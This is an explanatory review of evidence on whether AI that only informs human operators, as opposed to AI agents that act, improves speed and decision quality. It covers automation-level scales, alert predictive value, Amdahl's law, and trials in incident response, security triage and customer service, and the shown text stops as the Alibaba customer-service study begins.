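# AI that informs human operators and AI that acts: the evidence on speed and decision quality

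## What counts as a monitoring-only AI system, and what is it compared with?

Monitoring-only AI is software that observes a process, raises alerts, diagnoses faults or recommends what to do, and leaves every action to a person. Examples include collision warnings in cars and programs that mark suspicious areas on medical scans. An autonomous agent, by contrast, acts without a person approving each action. The operator is the person responsible for acting, such as an on-call engineer, a clinician, a driver or a service worker. An organisation whose system detects problems well will eventually ask whether it should also deal with them, and many of the studies the organisation might consult don't provide an answer.

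*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes two systems that help Google's site reliability engineers (the staff who keep its services running) diagnose faults. When a service begins to return errors, a system named AI Alert intercepts the alert before it reaches the on-call engineer. It spends about two minutes querying monitoring data, logs, records of recent changes and maps of which services depend on which, then adds its findings to the alert with links to the data. A companion system, Incident Hypothesis, adds one credible lead, such as a faulty software release, and steps for checking it. AI Alert is read-only and cannot change anything in the running service. The engineer may roll back the release, move traffic away from the failing machines, or reject the lead and look elsewhere.

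### Stages and levels of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the outage, these stages are collecting the logs, linking the errors to the new release, choosing a rollback over a restart, and running the rollback. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. AI Alert does most of the gathering and part of the analysis. A system that also recommends the rollback takes on part of choosing the action, but the engineer still carries it out. Parasuraman and colleagues added that automation changes human work and does not simply replace it. For example, an engineer given a suggested cause has to check it instead of searching for one.

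Sheridan and Verplank (1978) had earlier described degrees of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of undersea vehicles with manipulators and sensors that a person controls remotely. According to a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they proposed their scale to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not, and never intended it as guidance for design. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) gives the scale with ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a short list and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 upwards it acts first. It then tells the person what it did at level 7, only if asked at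 level 8, only at its own discretion at level 9, and not at all at level 10.

Monitoring-only AI occupies levels 2 to 4 of the automation scale. At level 6, the system acts unless the operator objects, and systems at that level or above count as agents. Cummings notes that critics fault such scales for assigning each function to either the person or the machine and neglecting what the two might do together. She makes a more modest case for the scales, as a common language for engineers to debate designs.

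The table below shows how Papapanagiotou and colleagues divide the work at each of the five levels in Google's scale for operating its services. Their own table lists approval under the heading "Mitigate", but their text calls it approval.

| Level | Work the system does | Work left to a person |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Monitoring only | Investigating, approving a response, carrying it out, and directing any longer sequence of steps |
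| L1, assisted | Monitoring and investigating | Approving, carrying out, directing |
| L2, partial | The same, plus carrying out the change | Approving and directing |
| L3, high | The same, plus approving its own actions | Directing |
| L4, full | All of it | None |

The engineer who is given a suggested cause is working at L1. At L2, the system prepares a change and executes it once a person has approved. At L3, it acts without approval, but only on bounded actions in well-defined situations. At L4, it plans a series of steps, monitors their effect and changes the plan if they fail. Google asks for stronger evidence each time a system moves up a level. One product can also work at several levels. Google's AI Operator agent works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents, and a safety layer sends an L3 request back to a human approver when the risk looks high. Some systems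 listed at L1 also do more than monitor. Google's engineers include a command-line assistant that can start a traffic drain, subject to a safety check.

Level numbers mean different things on different scales. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts these five roles. An agent at level 4 on this scale still stops for a person's approval in specified risky cases, whereas Google's L4 does not. The lowest level includes both assistants that only suggest actions and those that carry them out after approval, which Google separates into L1 and L2. Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate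 from capability. A developer can require a very capable model to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a narrow task. If they are right, greater capability alone does not settle whether a model should be allowed to act.

Drafts and recommendations count as informing if a person must act on them. A service worker who receives a suggested reply is an informed operator, whether they edit it or send it unchanged. If the reply is sent automatically after thirty seconds, the system is acting, even though the worker could have stopped it. Systems at Google's L2 are harder to place, because an engineer may approve a prepared rollback by pressing one button, just as the worker may send a prepared reply. But the L2 system has the power to change the service and carries out the whole plan once the engineer agrees, so it informs until approval and acts afterward. Results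 from such systems are therefore evidence about how well people judge a proposal, but any time saved in execution should be attributed to the automation.

### The four arrangements that studies compare

There are four ways to divide the work for the same outage. A human alone gets only the alert and investigates. An informed human gets the alert with the suggested cause and then decides. A supervised agent rolls the release back while the engineer watches and can take over, and AI alone rolls it back with nobody watching. These arrangements can also be mixed, as in selective automation, where the AI decides some cases, usually those where it is confident, and passes the rest to people.

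Most experiments compare the informed human only with a human working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Only 171 of those results, about 9 percent, came with a measurement of the AI working by itself. This share describes only research on humans and AI together, because the collection excluded studies that didn't test both a human alone and a human with AI.

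The choice of comparison matters because people assisted by an AI can do better than people working unaided but worse than the AI acting alone. Suppose engineers resolve 60 percent of outages within an hour unaided and 70 percent with suggested causes, while the system acting alone would resolve 80 percent. A study that compared only the engineers with and without suggestions would correctly find an improvement, but it would not show that keeping the engineers in the decision lowered the rate by 10 points. Its findings would be the same if the system alone would resolve only 50 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore distinguish augmentation, where the combination beats the person, from synergy, where it beats whichever of the person and the AI does better alone.

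Under some conditions a trial of advice can still place limits on how the AI would have done. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, worked this out for bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there decides whether an arrested person must deposit cash to be released or may go on a signature. In a randomly chosen part of the hearings the judge saw a recommendation that a formula computed from risk scores. A false negative is a release on signature after which the person misses court or commits a crime; a false positive is cash bail for someone who would have done neither. They define the risk of any way of deciding as

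R = p(false negative) + ℓ × p(false positive),

where each p is a share of all cases and ℓ expresses how bad a false positive is compared with a false negative.

Once the judge has demanded cash, nobody can observe how the person would have behaved after release on a signature, so false positives cannot be counted. Randomisation gets around this problem when researchers compare the judge's decisions with and without the recommendation. Random assignment puts the same mix of people into both groups, so the total of false positives and true negatives (correct releases) is the same in each. Researchers can count the true negatives, and if the recommendation raises their share by two points, it must have lowered the share of false positives by two points.

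The formula alone can't be evaluated the same way. Where the judge set cash bail and the formula favoured a signature, the outcome of the formula's choice is unknown, so the data give only a range for its error rate relative to the judge's. The judge departed from the formula in about 30 percent of hearings where the judge didn't see its recommendation and about 25 percent where the judge did. The ranges were still narrow enough for Ben-Michael and colleagues to conclude that the formula alone would have made more errors than the judge on missed court dates and on new violent crime. The method requires the system's recommendation for every case, including those where no one saw it, so an outage study can't use it if the suggested cause is logged only when the engineer receives it.

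### What a fair comparison of informing with acting needs

A fair test uses the same model, the same cases and the same outcome measure. If last year's model advises and this year's acts, the difference in results may be due to a year of progress. Mismatching the cases is an easier mistake to make. Google lets AI Operator act without approval only on minor incidents, so comparing repair times for those incidents with repair times for the ones engineers handle would favor the agent, whatever its skill. The outcome measure must also match, because a diagnosis score for the adviser cannot be compared with a repair time for the agent.

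*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) came close to meeting all three conditions. In the study, 243 people in 81 groups of three traded coloured chips, which had a different private value for each player. Every group played three games in random order, with the same language model in a different role each time. As Advisor, the model recommended a move, which the player could revise. As Coach, it commented on the player's own plan. As Delegate, it moved for the player, who could not veto the move. The score was the gain from trade as a share of the largest possible gain.

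The figures for play without AI come from an earlier experiment with matching recruitment, pay and interface, but participants were not randomly assigned between that condition and the others. The model also used about ten seconds of each 60-second turn, which left players less time to weigh the Advisor's recommendation. The Delegate's moves needed no weighing. Time pressure may therefore explain some of the difference between advising and acting in this game.

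The experiment also shows why access to a system and use of it are separate quantities. Zhu and colleagues gave each group access to one role per game and let players ignore it. With the Delegate available, 64.6 percent of players used it for at least one proposal. The effect of access, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect, averages over everyone who had the option, and here it was a gain of 0.028 on the individual score. Dividing by the share of users gives an estimated effect of use:

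0.028 ÷ 0.646 ≈ 0.043.

Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero after correction for multiple tests. The division also assumes that access has no effect on people who never use the tool. That assumption fails in this game because players who make every move by hand still trade with others who delegate. The effect of access, which includes staff who ignore the tool, is useful to an employer deciding whether to install it, while the effect of use is useful to an engineer deciding whether to open a suggestion.

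### Study designs and measures

In a randomised trial, chance decides who or what gets the AI, so that other differences between the groups even out. Software companies call this an A/B test, and Google runs them on Incident Hypothesis. Comparing the months before and after an installation gives weaker evidence, since staffing, workload and the software may also have changed. If researchers randomise incidents, the same engineer works both with and without the AI, and may apply lessons from an assisted outage to an unassisted one. Ben-Michael and colleagues had to assume that no such carry-over took place between hearings, and used only first arrests to make the assumption more plausible. Randomising people or teams instead avoids most of this problem but requires many more of them.

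Much of the research on AI advice to clinicians evidently took place without real patients. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of clinicians with AI advice. Of these, 26 were surveys, 17 used simulated settings, and two took place in real clinical work. In 12 studies, the researchers scripted the advice themselves. The review included only studies that had at least 30 participants and tested some influence on the result, so it does not cover the whole field.

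The basic measures for systems that raise alerts are sensitivity, the share of real problems that the system flags, and specificity, the share of normal cases that it leaves unflagged. Operators also experience its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, which depends heavily on how rare the problem is. If 100 of 10,000 checks of a service coincide with a real fault, a system with 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity flags 90 of the faults, but also 495 of the 9,900 normal cases. Only about 15 percent of its 585 alerts are correct, so an engineer who starts to distrust the system has good reason to.

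Speed in incident response usually means time to mitigate, which runs from the start of an incident to the end of its harm to users. Moving traffic to healthy machines can end the harm hours before anyone understands the fault, so a system that identifies the cause sooner does not necessarily shorten this time. More generally, process measures, such as diagnostic accuracy, record whether people did the work better, while outcome measures, such as patient survival or outage length, record whether the final result improved. In the review by Jackson and colleagues, 26 of the 33 studies that measured performance with AI used accuracy.

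Other studies count how often people agree with the AI, or how often they change their minds after seeing its answer. An override is a decision to reject or change what the AI recommends. A low override rate may mean that the advice is good or that nobody is checking it, and distinguishing the two requires a record of which recommendations were wrong. Shadow mode provides this record by running the system on live cases and logging what it would have done, without anyone seeing or acting on its advice. AI Alert is read-only but not in shadow mode, because the engineer reads its findings and may act differently as a result.

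## How can information alone speed up or improve a decision, and what limits the gain?

To resolve a problem, an operator has to learn of it, turn their attention to it, find its cause, choose a response and carry it out. AI that only monitors can shorten every step except the last, which it affects only by changing which response the operator chooses.

### Which steps information can shorten

Earlier detection saves time when people would otherwise be slow to notice a fault. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024 in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*. Customers and engineers, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents in generative-AI services, compared with 13.7 percent in other services. Many of the generative-AI incidents also went to the wrong team first, which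 Chen and colleagues attribute to human reporting. A better monitor could therefore save time by raising the alarm sooner and sending it to the right people.

An alert has no effect until someone reads it. An engineer busy with another outage may leave it for twenty minutes, and a faster detector does not shorten that wait. Once the engineer reads the alert, a suggested cause narrows the search, and a recommended response reduces the time spent choosing a remedy.

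Execution is often the slowest step, and information has the least effect on it. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, examined 156 severe incidents over three months in a service that runs AI models. Automated monitors caught 115 of them before customers did, and language-model tools helped engineers with triage, but most cases still needed human decisions. Engineers resolved 44 incidents with a hotfix, an urgent change to code or configuration. Hotfixes took longest because engineers had to validate them, while restarting machines or rerouting traffic was quicker. An AI adviser can therefore shorten execution by pointing out when a restart is enough. The gain may be small, because engineers under pressure already prefer quick remedies. In the incidents that Chen and colleagues analysed, code bugs caused 21.5 percent, but only 7.6 percent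 were fixed by changing code.

In another 75 of the 156 incidents, engineers only watched, typically because the fault was temporary or repaired itself. A faster diagnosis would have freed the engineers sooner, but users would have waited just as long.

### How much time a faster step saves

Let f be the share of total time that the AI affects, and k how many times faster that part becomes. The time that remains, as a share of the original, is

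1 − f + f/k.

If diagnosis takes 45 percent of an incident's duration, doubling its speed shortens the incident by 22.5 percent, so a two-hour incident would end after 93 minutes. Making diagnosis ten times as fast would save 40.5 percent, and even instant diagnosis would save only 45 percent, twice the saving from the first doubling.

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, after a 1967 argument about the limits of adding processors to a computer. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to work with AI agents, where the part that needs human thought limits the overall speedup. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on hardware design, gives an example in which engineers spend 20 percent of a project generating a design. Generating it 20 times faster makes the whole project only 1.235 times faster, and even instant generation would make it only 1.25 times faster. The 20 percent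 is an illustrative assumption, so anyone using the formula has to measure f in their own workplace.

The formula assumes that the steps follow one another. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems diagnose cloud failures, describes engineers as finding the root cause and then choosing a mitigation based on it. Chen and colleagues observe that mitigation often happens during diagnosis, in which case the formula can overstate the saving.

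Reading and checking the AI's output also takes time, and wrong leads take more. In the two-hour incident, diagnosis lasts 54 minutes and a correct lead saves 27. Suppose checking any lead takes 10 minutes, and three leads in ten are wrong and add another 20 minutes each. The average saving is then 0.7 × 27 − 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 2.9 minutes. Correct leads could therefore halve diagnosis time, before counting the time spent checking them, while the monthly average barely changes.

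The share f also varies from one incident to the next. Ranganathan and colleagues report that a quarter of incidents took more than about 32 hours to mitigate in April 2025, and more than about 49 hours in May. They link the rise to manual remedies such as hotfixes. Saving half an hour of diagnosis makes little difference to incidents that long.

### How many alerts are correct

A system's positive predictive value (PPV) follows from its sensitivity Se, its specificity Sp and the prevalence p, the share of cases that are real problems. The system correctly flags a share Se × p of all cases and wrongly flags a share (1 − Sp) × (1 − p). Dividing the correct alerts by all alerts gives

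PPV = Se × p / [Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)].

With 1 percent prevalence, 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity, this gives 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15 percent. Perfect sensitivity would raise the figure only to 17 percent, because the many normal cases would still produce most of the alerts. Specificity matters far more, as the table shows for a system with 90 percent sensitivity.

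| Prevalence | PPV at 95% specificity | PPV at 99% specificity | PPV at 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% | 47% |
| 1% | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 10% | 67% | 91% | 99% |

Laboratory studies can mislead about how operators respond to alarms because, as Schuler (2024) notes in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, experimenters usually make hazards more frequent than they are in real work. In Schuler's example, 40 of 100 events are hazards, and a detector with 80 percent sensitivity and 60 percent specificity is right in 57 percent of its alarms. If only 1 percent of events were hazards, the same detector would be right in about 2 percent of its alarms, and few operators would treat it the same way. In a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, Schuler found that as the share of correct alarms fell, people checked more alarms and obeyed fewer without checking.

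Whether they can check makes a large difference. Schuler describes laboratory experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014) in which people ran a simulated chemical plant. When most alarms were false and nobody could verify them, participants left many unanswered. Participants who could verify an alarm ignored far fewer, but a heavier second task led them to ignore alarms again. (Over long use, the same neglect goes by the name of alert fatigue.)

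An alert that is usually wrong may still be useful if the operator has separate evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1 percent of patients. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy patients. After a single flag, the chance of disease is 6.5 percent. If both flag the patient, and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1 percent, which may be enough to justify treatment.

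### What an alert is worth

A correct alert improves a decision only if the person would otherwise have erred and then follows it. Counting a late response as an error, the average value of an alert is

V = P(right) × P(person would have erred, given right) × P(person follows, given both) × B − C_false − C_attention.

B is the benefit of correcting one error. C_false is the average loss from false alarms, including good decisions that people abandon because of them, and C_attention is the burden of reading and checking. The probabilities have to be conditional because people and AI systems often find the same cases hard, so a system that is right 90 percent of the time may be right mainly in cases the operator also gets right.

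Suppose that 15 percent of alerts are right, that the engineer would have missed one in five of those faults, and that the engineer follows half of the alerts that would have helped. Only 1.5 percent of alerts then correct an error. If each correction is worth £2,000, the gain is £30 per alert. If attention costs £20 per alert and false alarms add an average of £15, the average loss is £5 per alert. Raising specificity to 99 percent would increase the gain to about £95 per alert and also reduce the cost of false alarms.

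*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measured how people responded to correct and incorrect AI advice across ten datasets and more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The AI disagreed with the person and was right in 21 percent of cases, and people adopted its answer in 34 percent of those. It disagreed and was wrong in 13 percent of cases, and people kept their own answer in 80 percent of those. Multiplying these averages gives a gain in accuracy of about 7 percentage points from good advice and a loss of about 2.6 points from bad advice. The net gain is roughly 4.5 points, but this is approximate because the averages cover different tasks. The paper's separate estimates of aided and unaided accuracy imply a gain nearer 3 points. People turned down correct advice in about 14 percent of all cases,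 a larger share than any of these gains or losses.

This reluctance appears to be common. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people depend more on an aid as it becomes more reliable, but not as much as the improvement justifies, so they fall further short of the best possible result.

Urging people to accept more advice would make bad advice more harmful. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that when the AI was misleading, correct answers fell from 51 to 34 percent among non-experts in an art task and from 51 to 44 percent among professionals in a dermatology task. In the art task, participants who did better against misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct. Some had apparently learned to resist advice in general without being able to tell which advice was bad.

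A system can help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones by indicating when it is likely to be right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested this with 110 people, who received advice from AIs that were all correct 66 percent of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Average accuracy after advice ranged from 67 to 78 percent across the five groups, and people did better with AIs whose confidence was more informative.

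Attending to advice takes time, which is easiest to see when the advice contains no information. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, asked students to sort shapes into two categories as quickly as they could. Correct responses were slower with an aid that was right half the time, no better than chance, than with no aid. An aid that was right 82 percent of the time did not make them significantly faster. Each decision took a second or two at most, so an aid could save little time. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) addresses this problem with an adviser that subtracts the burden of advising from the expected improvement and gives advice only when the result is positive.

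### Why an accurate alert can be worth nothing

If any of the three probabilities in the formula is zero, or if B is zero, there is no benefit, however accurate the system is. An alert that correctly identifies a faulty release as the cause of a problem doesn't help an engineer who is already rolling it back or has no means of acting on the alert. A test of the detector alone would count the alert as a success in both cases. In emergency dispatch, where developers have built systems to recognise cardiac arrest during calls, *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) identified two randomised trials, which showed no consistent improvement across dispatch outcomes.

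Amin and colleagues define the value of a source of information as the largest reduction in expected loss that anyone could get by using it perfectly. The value of an AI to a particular person is the value of the AI's information and the person's own knowledge together, minus the value of that knowledge alone. An AI that mainly summarises an X-ray may therefore be very useful to a novice but almost worthless to a specialist who has just read the same X-ray. Improving the AI's accuracy on that X-ray may change little for the specialist.

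The person's actual gain is this added value minus a penalty for using the advice badly, so it can be negative. Amin and colleagues focus on the error of treating the AI's advice as independent evidence when it rests on facts the person has already counted. Suppose an engineer estimates a quantity from eight equally good readings, together with prior knowledge worth one more. An AI correctly reports the average of two of those same readings. If the engineer treats the report as two new readings, those two readings count double. Under the model's assumptions, the expected squared error is then about 12 percent higher than if the engineer had ignored the report.

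### Is there a minimum reliability for a useful aid?

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon (2007), in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, gave the best-known estimate of how reliable a diagnostic aid must be to help. They defined reliability as the share of all cases, both problems and normal ones, that the aid classifies correctly. Below about 70 percent, people tended to do worse with an aid than without one.

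Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explain how Wickens and Dixon obtained the figure. Wickens and Dixon selected experiments that compared an imperfect aid with no aid, gave people all the raw data the aid had, and warned or trained them about its errors. They found 35 comparisons, from 16 studies by Rein and colleagues' count and 20 by Schuler's. They scored each comparison from −2 to 2, according to whether the aid made performance significantly worse or better. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero at 70 percent reliability, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 63 to 77 percent. Reliability explained 41 percent of the variation in the scores.

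People who have all the raw data can in principle ignore a poor aid and do no worse than they would without it. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) suggest in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that people may keep depending on the aid even when they would do better to ignore it.

Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies. They dropped several original studies that lacked a suitable baseline, and replaced the scores with effect sizes, which measure how large a difference is as well as its direction. The line now crossed zero at 65 percent, close to the original figure, but the confidence interval ran from 39 to 72 percent. Only two studies showed any harm. Both came from the same research group, used similar tasks and had people handle the aided task alongside more important work. Without these two studies there would be no crossing point,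 so the threshold may reflect busy operators in flight simulators more than diagnostic aids in general.

Reliability is also a poor guide when problems are rare. The system with 15 percent predictive value from the earlier example classifies about 95 percent of cases correctly, but a system that never raised an alert would score 99 percent. Rein and colleagues ran into this problem with a tool that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. The tool's reliability was above the whole confidence interval when they counted a large set of correctly ignored aircraft pairs, and below it when they left those pairs out. They looked for a threshold in predictive value instead, but found no reliable relationship with performance in the studies they had.

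Later experiments show that the form of the advice and the skill of the person both matter. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), people looking for faults were faster and more accurate with a 70 percent reliable AI that explained its output, but without the explanations the AI gave no advantage over working unaided. In *Beyond Accuracy*, an AI below the supposed threshold, at 66 percent, helped people improve from 55 to 73 percent accuracy, probably in part because they were so weak at the task. The model of Amin and colleagues likewise has no single threshold. Even a weak AI helps if it draws on evidence the person lacks, but if their evidence overlaps moderately, the AI does harm until it is capable enough. To know whether an aid is good enough, an organisation needs to measure how well its own operators do without it and which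 cases they get wrong.

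## When has AI that only informs made operators faster?

Google ran an A/B test with its own engineers of Incident Hypothesis, a system that gives an on-call engineer a single lead on the cause of an outage. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, the lead cut the mean time to mitigate by 10 percent, with engineers still choosing and carrying out the response.

### Incident response at Google and Meta

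Incident Hypothesis starts when someone declares an incident. It gathers unusual monitoring readings, application logs, the service's playbooks (written instructions for known faults) and records of similar past incidents. A language model turns this material into the lead, which appears in the incident tools the engineer already has open.

The read-only AI Alert begins earlier, before the engineer has seen the alert, so a long search could take more time than it saves. It queries many sources at once to stay within its time budget of about two minutes. Two minutes is still a long time for teams like the one Google Cloud describes, whose engineers typically have five minutes to acknowledge an alert. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give no separate figure for the time AI Alert saves.

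They credit another tool, Investigation Dashboards, with cutting the mean time to mitigate the incidents it supports by roughly 44 percent. It gives the engineer a page of evidence about the current incident, so they don't have to search through fixed dashboards. The tool runs in parallel more than a hundred "troubleshooters", programs contributed by product teams that check for particular symptoms. Machine-learning models flag unusual movements in the monitoring data. The tool then relates these to the alert, selects those worth investigating and tries to determine whether one of them, such as a recent release, caused the incident. Anomaly detection alone nearly tripled the number of findings, although extra findings help an engineer only if they point to the fault.

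The 10 percent figure is better supported because the hypothesis was assigned at random. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe no comparison group for the 44 percent figure. The tool depends on checks that teams have already written, so the incidents it supports may also be more familiar than others and easier to resolve. The dashboards also let engineers run remedies directly from playbooks, so part of the saving may come from faster execution. If diagnosis takes 45 percent of an incident, as in the earlier example, engineers would have to diagnose about 1.3 times as fast to save 10 percent overall. To save 44 percent, they would have to eliminate diagnosis almost entirely. Neither figure comes with a sample size or margin of error, and both come from the company that built the tools.

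Google also reports a benefit from earlier detection. Its Detectr system reads social media, support requests and product forums, discards irrelevant posts, groups the rest into possible outages and sends a report to the team concerned. Papapanagiotou and colleagues estimate that it has spared customers hundreds of hours of disruption in total, but this figure can't be converted into a percentage without the number and length of the outages.

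Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Diviner*, report an even larger difference at Meta. Incidents in which engineers had help from Diviner took about 52 percent less time from detection to mitigation than unassisted ones (95 percent confidence interval, 46 to 58 percent). Diviner only advises the engineers, who decide what to do. A lead program plans the investigation and hands separate questions to worker programs, which query Meta's systems and return what they find. The software records whether each query returned data, found nothing or failed, so a search that timed out is not counted as evidence that a component is healthy.

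Nobody randomised these incidents, and the Meta service teams that supply Diviner with their own diagnostic checks may also handle incidents better in other ways. When compared with the causes responders later confirmed, Diviner's findings were exactly right in only 45 percent of scored cases and pointed in a useful direction in 60 percent. Part of its advantage may come from starting early. Its own alerts trigger it roughly half an hour before an incident reaches the thresholds that call in engineers, and half of its investigations finish within about 15 minutes, so its findings may be ready when the engineer arrives. Responders' estimated effort before mitigation fell by only about 15 percent, so users gained much more time than staff did.

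### Security analysts and administrators

Microsoft has published a far larger figure for an agent that helps security analysts sort suspicious emails. Employees of large companies report hundreds or thousands of these emails a week, most of them harmless, and an analyst has to find the real attacks. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which analysts with the agent identified up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, but most of that gain depends on letting the agent act.

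Bono, who works for Microsoft, recruited 167 security analysts from outside the company and gave each 25 emails to classify. The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. A control group of 52 analysts received them in random order. Another 56, the "aware" group, got the emails that the agent considered malicious at the top of the queue, along with its verdicts and reasons. The remaining 59, the "blind" group, got the same order without knowing that an AI had arranged it. The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono inserted two false verdicts into each queue to see how analysts would respond to mistakes.

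In Microsoft's product, the agent closes the emails it judges harmless and analysts never see them. But everyone in the trial worked through the whole queue, and Bono calculated the product's effect afterwards by combining the analysts' results on flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the rest. With 11 malicious emails in 93, an unaided analyst reads about 8.5 emails for every malicious one, while an analyst with a perfect filter reads only the malicious ones. Bono attributes 83 percent of the gain to this filtering and 17 percent to the agent's verdicts and explanations. By that split, filtering alone would multiply output by about 5.6, and the verdicts and explanations would raise the multiple to 6.5. The multiple would drop to 3.1 if a fifth of the emails were malicious, the agent flagged 80 percent of those, and 80 percent of the emails it flagged were malicious.

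The figure of 6.5 therefore measures selective automation. The effect of information alone shows in the full queue, which the aware group finished in 11 percent less time than the control group. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.47). The aware group did spend 53 percent longer on each malicious email.

The agent's advice also changed analysts' accuracy. Of the harmless emails that the agent had cleared, analysts correctly cleared 86 percent when they saw its advice, against 65 percent when they didn't. When the agent wrongly labelled a malicious email as harmless, analysts who saw its advice missed the email 46 percent of the time, against 17 percent in the control group. Bono treats this as a reason to let the agent close the emails it labels harmless, because analysts who see its verdict add little protection. The same results could instead support having analysts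 examine a sample of those emails without seeing the verdict.

Microsoft's other trial is a cleaner test of AI that only informs. Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, studied an agent that suggests changes to conditional access policies, the rules that determine who can sign in to an organisation's systems and how. They hired 162 administrators through the freelance marketplace Upwork to work on the simulated records of a small organisation, and randomly gave 79 of them access to the agent's suggestions. All participants could search the web and use other AI tools, so the trial measured what the specialised agent added to these.

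There were four tasks, each with a maximum score of 1. For the missing policies, this was an F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and is low if either is low. The "baseline" is a standard set of security policies that every organisation should have.

| Task | Average score without the agent | Average score with it | Time saved at equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find two policies to merge | 0.44 | 0.60 | 60% |
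| Find missing baseline policies | 0.15 | 0.46 | 31% |
| Plan the rollout of a policy in phases | 0.72 | 0.85 | 37% |
| Add new users to the right policies | 0.49 | 0.76 | 45% |
| All four | 1.80 | 2.66 | 43% |

The total score rose by 48 percent. The time savings are harder to interpret because Bono and colleagues adjusted them to avoid rewarding people who gave up quickly. For the merging and new-user tasks, they compared only participants who had answered correctly. Fewer people succeeded without the agent, so those compared may not be alike in the two groups. For the other tasks, they estimated how much longer the control group would have needed to match the score of the group with the agent. The unadjusted total time still fell by about 35 percent.

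Microsoft employees designed and analysed both trials of the company's products. Participants earned between $15 and $85, depending on their combined speed and accuracy, and had no ordinary duties to distract them. In the access-policy trial, a language model graded the rollout plans. Bono and colleagues caution that their simulation left out the compliance rules and working habits of real organisations.

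Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) also used simulated work. It randomly assigned 148 security analysts to use either conventional tools or Dropzone AI, which investigates alerts and presents its findings for a person to assess. Each analyst handled two alerts. Those with Dropzone finished 45 percent faster on an alert about unauthorised access to cloud storage and 61 percent faster on one about a series of failed logins.

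The reports of its accuracy results are harder to reconcile. The Alliance gives improvements of 22 and 29 percent. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) lists accuracy of 97 percent with Dropzone and 86 percent without it on the storage alert, and 85 and 81 percent on the login alert, which are relative improvements of only about 13 and 5 percent. The two sets of figures presumably use different scores. Completeness fell from one alert to the next by 29 percent among analysts with conventional tools and by 16 percent among those with Dropzone. The Alliance interprets the smaller drop as resistance to fatigue, but two alerts make a weak test of fatigue, and the login alert may have been harder to document.

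The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) describes Dropzone as a corporate member that supports the project but has no influence over its content. The Alliance's own researchers analysed the data. But Dropzone benefits from the result, and the trial did not include the false alarms that arrive all day in a working security centre.

The gains in these simulated tasks were typical of controlled trials. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on generative AI at work, found productivity gains of 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials, 15 to 30 percent in field experiments and generally less in natural experiments, where researchers study changes they did not arrange. More than 70 percent of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. An employer should therefore expect smaller gains than the 43 to 61 percent that Microsoft and the Alliance measured.

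### Customer service at Alibaba and a software company

The largest randomised trial of an AI tool that only informs took place in live customer service. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 recently hired workers at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, over four weeks in early 2024. The workers handled about 2.56 million text chats on matters such as refunds and returns. Two of the study's six authors work for Alibaba.

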